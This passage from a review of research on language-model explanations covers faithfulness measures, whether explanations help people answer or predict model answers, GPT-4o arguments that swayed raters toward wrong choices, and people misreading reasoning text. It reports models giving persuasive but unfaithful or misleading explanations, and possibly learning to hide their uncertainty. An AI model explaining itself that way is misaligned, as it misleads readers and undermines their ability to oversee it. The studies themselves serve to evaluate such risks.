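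| Model trained to do well on | Tested on | Improved on OpenBookQA | Improved on LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unlearning test | The other five measures | 24 of 30 cases | 23 of 25 cases |
| One of Lanham's four tests | Lanham's other three tests | 45 of 72 cases | 51 of 72 cases |

Training on the unlearning test improved scores on other measures most reliably. Training on one of Lanham and colleagues' four tests improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases across both datasets, but it improved scores on the other three tests much less reliably. On OpenBookQA, those scores improved in 62.5% of cases, while about half would improve if training had only random effects.

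Training a model to respond to inserted mistakes was least useful on OpenBookQA, where it improved results on the other three tests in only 7 of 18 cases. Across both datasets, it worsened the paraphrasing result in 8 of 12 cases. Sun, Wang and colleagues suggest that training can make a model react to every kind of change in the text, including changes that should not matter. A model passes the paraphrasing test by keeping its answer when the wording changes, but it passes the other three tests by reacting to changes.

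The gains were also small. Average scores across all measures rose by 0.013 when the model learned only from good examples and by 0.020 when it also learned from bad ones, on scales that run from −1 to 1 or from 0 to 1. The researchers got a larger gain by adding together the changes from two trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one for early answering and one for filler. This raised the early-answering score on OpenBookQA from 0.12 to 0.38, but the paraphrasing score moved further from its ideal value of zero, from −0.022 to −0.040.

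Accuracy on OpenBookQA improved in every configuration, by an average of 7.8% with good examples alone and 6.3% with both kinds. It hardly changed on LogiQA. So, at least in small models, it seems possible to make answers to science and commonsense questions of this type depend more on the reasoning without losing accuracy.

In one OpenBookQA question, the task is to pick a good strategy for improving health, given the fact that rest has a positive impact on health. The choices are a high-risk lifestyle, restaurant food, a business trip and a spa trip. Before training, Qwen2.5 7B chose the spa trip but wrote that its main benefit is often aesthetic or stress relief and might not amount to better health. After training, it wrote that a spa trip implies rest and connected this to the given fact.

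The later explanation is a better argument because it supports the answer, while the earlier one undermined it. It is less certain whether the later explanation also better describes how the model chose its answer. Sun, Wang and colleagues do not claim to have validated any of the six measures, because there is no independent record of a model's actual reasoning to compare them with. The earlier explanation may even have reported the model's real uncertainty about the spa trip, which it then learned in training to leave out.

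## Studies of how explanations affect the people who read them

An unfaithful explanation could still teach readers a fact or help them predict how the model will answer other questions. It might also persuade them of something false. Ratings of how much people like an explanation do not measure these effects, so researchers have compared what people answer, predict or believe with and without an explanation.

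### Whether explanations help people answer questions

In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) had people answer a question from StrategyQA or OpenBookQA, read a model's explanation and answer again. The researchers left out CommonsenseQA because people were already better at it than models, so people would have little to learn from the explanations.

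GPT-3 and two sizes of T5 generated the explanations. Five people answered each question, and the researchers used the majority answer. They then sorted the explanations by whether that answer was right before and after people read them.

| Group | First answer | Second answer | StrategyQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | Wrong | Right | 17.8% | 15.3% |
| Not useful | Right or wrong | Wrong | 35.0% | 54.9% |
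| Unsure | Right | Right | 47.2% | 29.9% |

GPT-3's explanations did slightly better than average, with 20.3% useful on StrategyQA and 16.1% on OpenBookQA.

These shares do not show whether the explanations raised accuracy overall, because the "not useful" group combines cases where readers stayed wrong with cases where the explanation misled them. On StrategyQA, 65.0% of the final answers were right, but the share of initial answers that were right could be anywhere from 47.2% to 82.2%. The study also had no comparison group that answered twice without an explanation. On a yes-or-no question, anyone who changes a wrong answer for any reason ends up right, so some of the "useful" explanations may not have taught the reader anything.

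A false explanation can also be useful by this definition. One question was whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance. After reading an explanation that dated the movement to the late 1600s and Capone's birth to 1888, readers changed their answer to "yes", which is correct. Both dates are wrong, since the movement flourished in the 1920s and Capone was born in 1899.

Joshi and colleagues then looked for what the helpful explanations had in common. Whether an explanation helped had almost no relation to whether the model had answered the question correctly, or to how similar the explanation was to a human one. For example, T5-Large trained on the full dataset had the highest accuracy on StrategyQA but also the largest share of explanations that were not useful, at 44.1%.

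People also judged which of eight properties each explanation had. No single property or pair was enough to predict that readers would answer correctly. In the researchers' statistical analysis, readers had about a 53% chance of answering correctly when an explanation combined six of the properties: good grammar, truth, conciseness, new information, a contrast between the choices and leakage of the answer. The other two, avoiding irrelevant statements and supporting the model's own answer, did not increase this chance. An explanation that supports the model's answer will mislead the reader if that answer is wrong.

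The analysis provides little evidence about any one property. Raters agreed poorly on the properties, with an average alpha between 0.17 and 0.27 depending on the source of the explanations. The most helpful pair of properties was good grammar and leakage, but the estimated effect was less than half its standard deviation.

Explanations that helped with one question also tended to help with related ones. For example, an explanation of why fruits rich in vitamin C can be bad for health could help someone answer whether oranges can be bad for health. Explanations that were not useful for the original question often lowered accuracy on the related ones. Joshi and colleagues used this finding to train T5-Large, rewarding explanations that helped other models answer related questions. The share of useful explanations rose from 15.1% to 17.0%, a gain of about nine of the 458 test questions. The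 share that were not useful fell from 44.1% to 40.2%, but the model's own accuracy also fell by two points.

### Predicting answers to related questions

Someone who relies on a model may want to predict its next answer, whether or not that answer will be right. In tests of leakage-adjusted simulatability, the explanation may state the answer to be predicted. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), who are not the team that developed REV, avoided this problem in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* by having readers predict the model's answers to other questions.

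One of their questions is whether it is hard to get a BLT (a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich) in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered "yes" and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork, and that bacon is pork. A reader would infer that GPT-4 would also say it is hard to find pork belly in Casablanca, but when the researchers asked, it answered "no". The explanation was sensible and relevant, yet it led readers to a wrong prediction.

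For each StrategyQA explanation, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote related yes-or-no questions. Three people judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each one. They could use their own general knowledge for anything the explanation left out. The researchers dropped questions to which it implied no answer, then calculated:

precision = questions the model answered as readers expected ÷ questions for which readers expected an answer

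Suppose GPT-4's explanation about the sandwich implies answers to eight of ten related questions, and GPT-4 gives the implied answer to six of those eight. The precision is 6 ÷ 8, or 75%.

On StrategyQA, the precision of GPT-3.5's explanations was 77.3% when it explained first and 76.8% when it answered first. The figures for GPT-4 were 81.1% and 83.9%. Explaining first therefore gave no clear advantage. Readers predicted an answer only when they thought the explanation implied one, but about a fifth of their predictions were still wrong.

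The explanations do not necessarily account for the remaining four-fifths. The models answered about 76% of the original questions correctly. If the related questions were about as hard, a reader who knew the right answers could have predicted the models' answers about 76% of the time without reading any explanation.

A separate check shows that the explanations influenced the predictions. Chen and colleagues took questions the model had answered correctly and had it generate explanations supporting the answer it had not chosen. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

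A reader's wrong prediction of a model's answer does not always mean that the model's explanation was unfaithful. If the explanation is that omnivores can use chopsticks, a reader who knows that pigs are omnivores will expect the model to answer that pigs can too. But a model that wrongly classifies pigs as herbivores could answer "no" without contradicting its explanation.

Chen and colleagues also had people rate how plausible the explanations were. They compared four explanations of each question and found almost no relation between plausibility and precision, with a Spearman correlation of 0.021. Different raters' plausibility scores had a correlation of 0.376, so disagreement about plausibility cannot fully explain the result. However, each precision score came from at most ten related questions, and this noise would make any real relation look weaker. The result still gives no reason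 to expect that more plausible explanations will help people predict a model better.

#### A comparison with no explanation

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added the missing comparison by having 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's answers both with and without its explanations. The volunteers saw a StrategyQA question and GPT-4's answer, and predicted how GPT-4 would answer a related question.

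The explanations raised accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%. With 700 predictions in each condition, the difference is 14 predictions, which could be due to chance. Accuracy was lower than in the earlier study, probably because volunteers had to guess even when the explanation implied no answer. The volunteers' average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5.

The volunteers' comments suggest that they did well when the explanation stated a rule they could apply to the related question. When the related question changed a condition that the explanation did not mention, the explanation helped them little. Some volunteers abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail. One reasoned that the explanation had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, so the model would call police work dangerous.

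Hong and Roth also used two language models in place of the volunteers. Explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 31 points on average and the stronger one's by about 15. The models' predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, so these larger gains are poor evidence that explanations help people.

### Arguments for and against the same choice

The studies so far mostly tested explanations of answers that models had chosen. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues had GPT-4o argue both for and against each answer to see how much its arguments changed people's judgement of everyday questions.

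They took 50 questions from CommonsenseQA and 50 from Social IQA, which covers people's feelings, motives and likely actions. They paired each question with its gold answer and with one randomly selected wrong choice, which gave 200 pairs. For each pair, GPT-4o wrote two arguments of at most two sentences each. They prompted it to argue for the required side "no matter what" and to be as creative as necessary.

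For a question about where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, the gold answer is "bedroom". GPT-4o's argument for this answer is that a bedroom is a private space, and its argument against is that people in many households share the bedroom. Each claim is true of some bedrooms, so a reader cannot dismiss either argument as false.

People rated how plausible each choice was after seeing the argument for it, the argument against it, or both. Five people rated each choice in each of these three conditions, giving 3,000 ratings. They used the same 1-to-5 scale as the researchers' 2024 study of doubtful gold answers, which supplied another 1,000 ratings from people who saw no argument. The researchers also collected 13,600 ratings from 17 language models. The table gives the average ratings for CommonsenseQA.

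| Argument shown | People: gold | People: wrong | OpenAI models: gold | OpenAI models: wrong | Other models: gold | Other models: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.35 | 2.41 | 4.30 | 2.24 | 3.64 | 2.40 |
| For the choice | 3.91 | 2.86 | 4.55 | 3.27 | 3.95 | 3.32 |
| Against the choice | 3.28 | 1.96 | 2.56 | 1.48 | 2.43 | 1.94 |
| Both | 3.70 | 2.24 | 3.76 | 2.49 | 3.28 | 2.70 |

An argument against the gold answer had the largest effect on people, lowering their rating of that answer by more than a point. An argument for a wrong choice raised their rating of that choice by 0.45. The length of an argument made almost no difference.

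People rated the gold answer lower after reading an argument for it. One question was about where a teacher was playing the piano and explaining a song to students. After people read GPT-4o's argument that "music room" was plausible because schools usually keep their pianos there, the answer's average rating fell by a full point. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes it seem less certain.

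Alternatively, the people who gave the earlier ratings may have used the scale differently. A comparison without those ratings still shows a clear effect. The gold answer scored 0.63 points higher with an argument for it than with one against it, and the wrong choice scored 0.90 points higher. Palta and colleagues also found that choices with high initial ratings gained less or lost more, which they call anchoring. Some of this would happen by chance, because an unusually high average of five ratings is likely to be lower the next time.

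The models' ratings changed more than people's in most conditions. The researchers had told the models to take the argument into account, which may explain some of the change. The OpenAI models may also have favoured arguments written by GPT-4o, another OpenAI model.

#### When a model can argue for any choice

People normally compare answers, so the gap between the ratings of right and wrong choices matters more than either rating alone. Without arguments, people rated the gold answers to CommonsenseQA questions 1.94 points above the wrong choices on average. When every choice came with an argument in its favour, the gap fell to 1.05 points, so the arguments made it harder to tell right answers from wrong ones.

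One-sided arguments could do more harm. The ratings in the table suggest that if a model argued against the gold answer and for a wrong one, people would still slightly prefer the gold answer (3.28 to 2.86), but the OpenAI models would prefer the wrong one (3.27 to 2.56). On Social IQA, even people rated the wrong choice slightly higher (2.81 to 2.72). These comparisons are only indicative, because nobody saw the two choices side by side with opposing arguments.

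A model usually explains only the answer it has chosen, so the reader never sees the argument it could have written for another. A convincing explanation is good evidence for an answer only if the model could not easily have written an equally convincing one for a wrong answer. When a question has several defensible choices, the model may be able to do so easily. A reader could also ask for the case against the answer, but this does not fully solve the problem. With both arguments, the gap on CommonsenseQA was 1.46 points, still smaller than with no argument.

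### Misreading of reasoning text

Readers can also misjudge how a model uses the text it writes before answering, a risk Levy and colleagues illustrated with their whiteboard comparison. Three of those researchers, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, had already studied this risk in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), which tested whether people could tell which sentences in a chain of reasoning affected a later one.

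Researchers studied the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 32B wrote for 15 school mathematics problems. To test whether a sentence depended on an earlier one, they deleted the earlier sentence, kept the rest and had the model write the later one again. If its meaning changed, they counted it as dependent on the deleted sentence. They turned off random word choice so that only the deletion could cause a change.

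Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions about which of four marked sentences affected a later sentence. Only one did, and each question also showed the beginning of what the model wrote when that one was missing. On average, people picked the right sentence 29.0% of the time, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. The most popular choice for each question was right only 40% of the time.

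In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model later writes, "Each sprint is 60 meters." A reader might think this came from the earlier sentence that gives the length of each sprint, but deleting that sentence made no difference. When "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" was deleted instead, the model began by working out something else.

This example also shows a limitation of the test. The problem gives the length of each sprint, so the model could still find that length after the researchers deleted the sentence repeating it. A reader who chose that sentence may have been right about which fact the model used. The test also detects changes to the next sentence, which need not affect the final answer. The low scores therefore show that people cannot predict the effect of deleting a sentence, but they may still understand important parts of the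 reasoning.

People scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 20.9% on Qwen3's. Levy and colleagues expect similar failures outside mathematics, but they did not test commonsense questions.

### The objection from easy questions

People can answer most commonsense questions without help, so studies that use them may be weak evidence of how explanations work in real use. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues argue that CommonsenseQA has no real application, since nobody needs a model to predict what a waiter will do at the end of a meal. They add that someone who already knows the answer has no reason to rely on the model, with or without an explanation. Of the 53 explanation datasets they reviewed, they judged 17 suitable for studying reliance on models. They recommended only four, where the model's mistakes also carry a more serious risk.

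The objection is hard to answer when measuring usefulness. By Joshi and colleagues' definition, an explanation can be useful only if the majority of readers answered wrongly before seeing it. That happens for only about 11% of CommonsenseQA questions, so at most about 11% of explanations could be useful. Some of those would support a doubtful gold answer.

Easy questions are well suited to testing whether people notice false or vacuous explanations, because readers can check the explanations themselves. Anyone who has handled a basketball can reject the claim that it is solid rubber, whereas few people could spot a similar mistake about a medicine. Levy and colleagues chose simple mathematics for a related reason, so that participants could concentrate on the reasoning.

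An argument can still influence people who are able to check it. Palta and colleagues' raters were judging everyday situations, and their ratings still changed. The researchers suggest that the risk of manipulation may be higher in specialised fields, where people know less. This is plausible, but they did not test it. People might consult other sources before making a medical decision, and they may change a rating more readily than a decision that affects them.

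Easy questions also do little to help readers judge faithfulness. Participants in Levy and colleagues' study could follow the mathematics, but they could not tell from this which sentences the model depended on.
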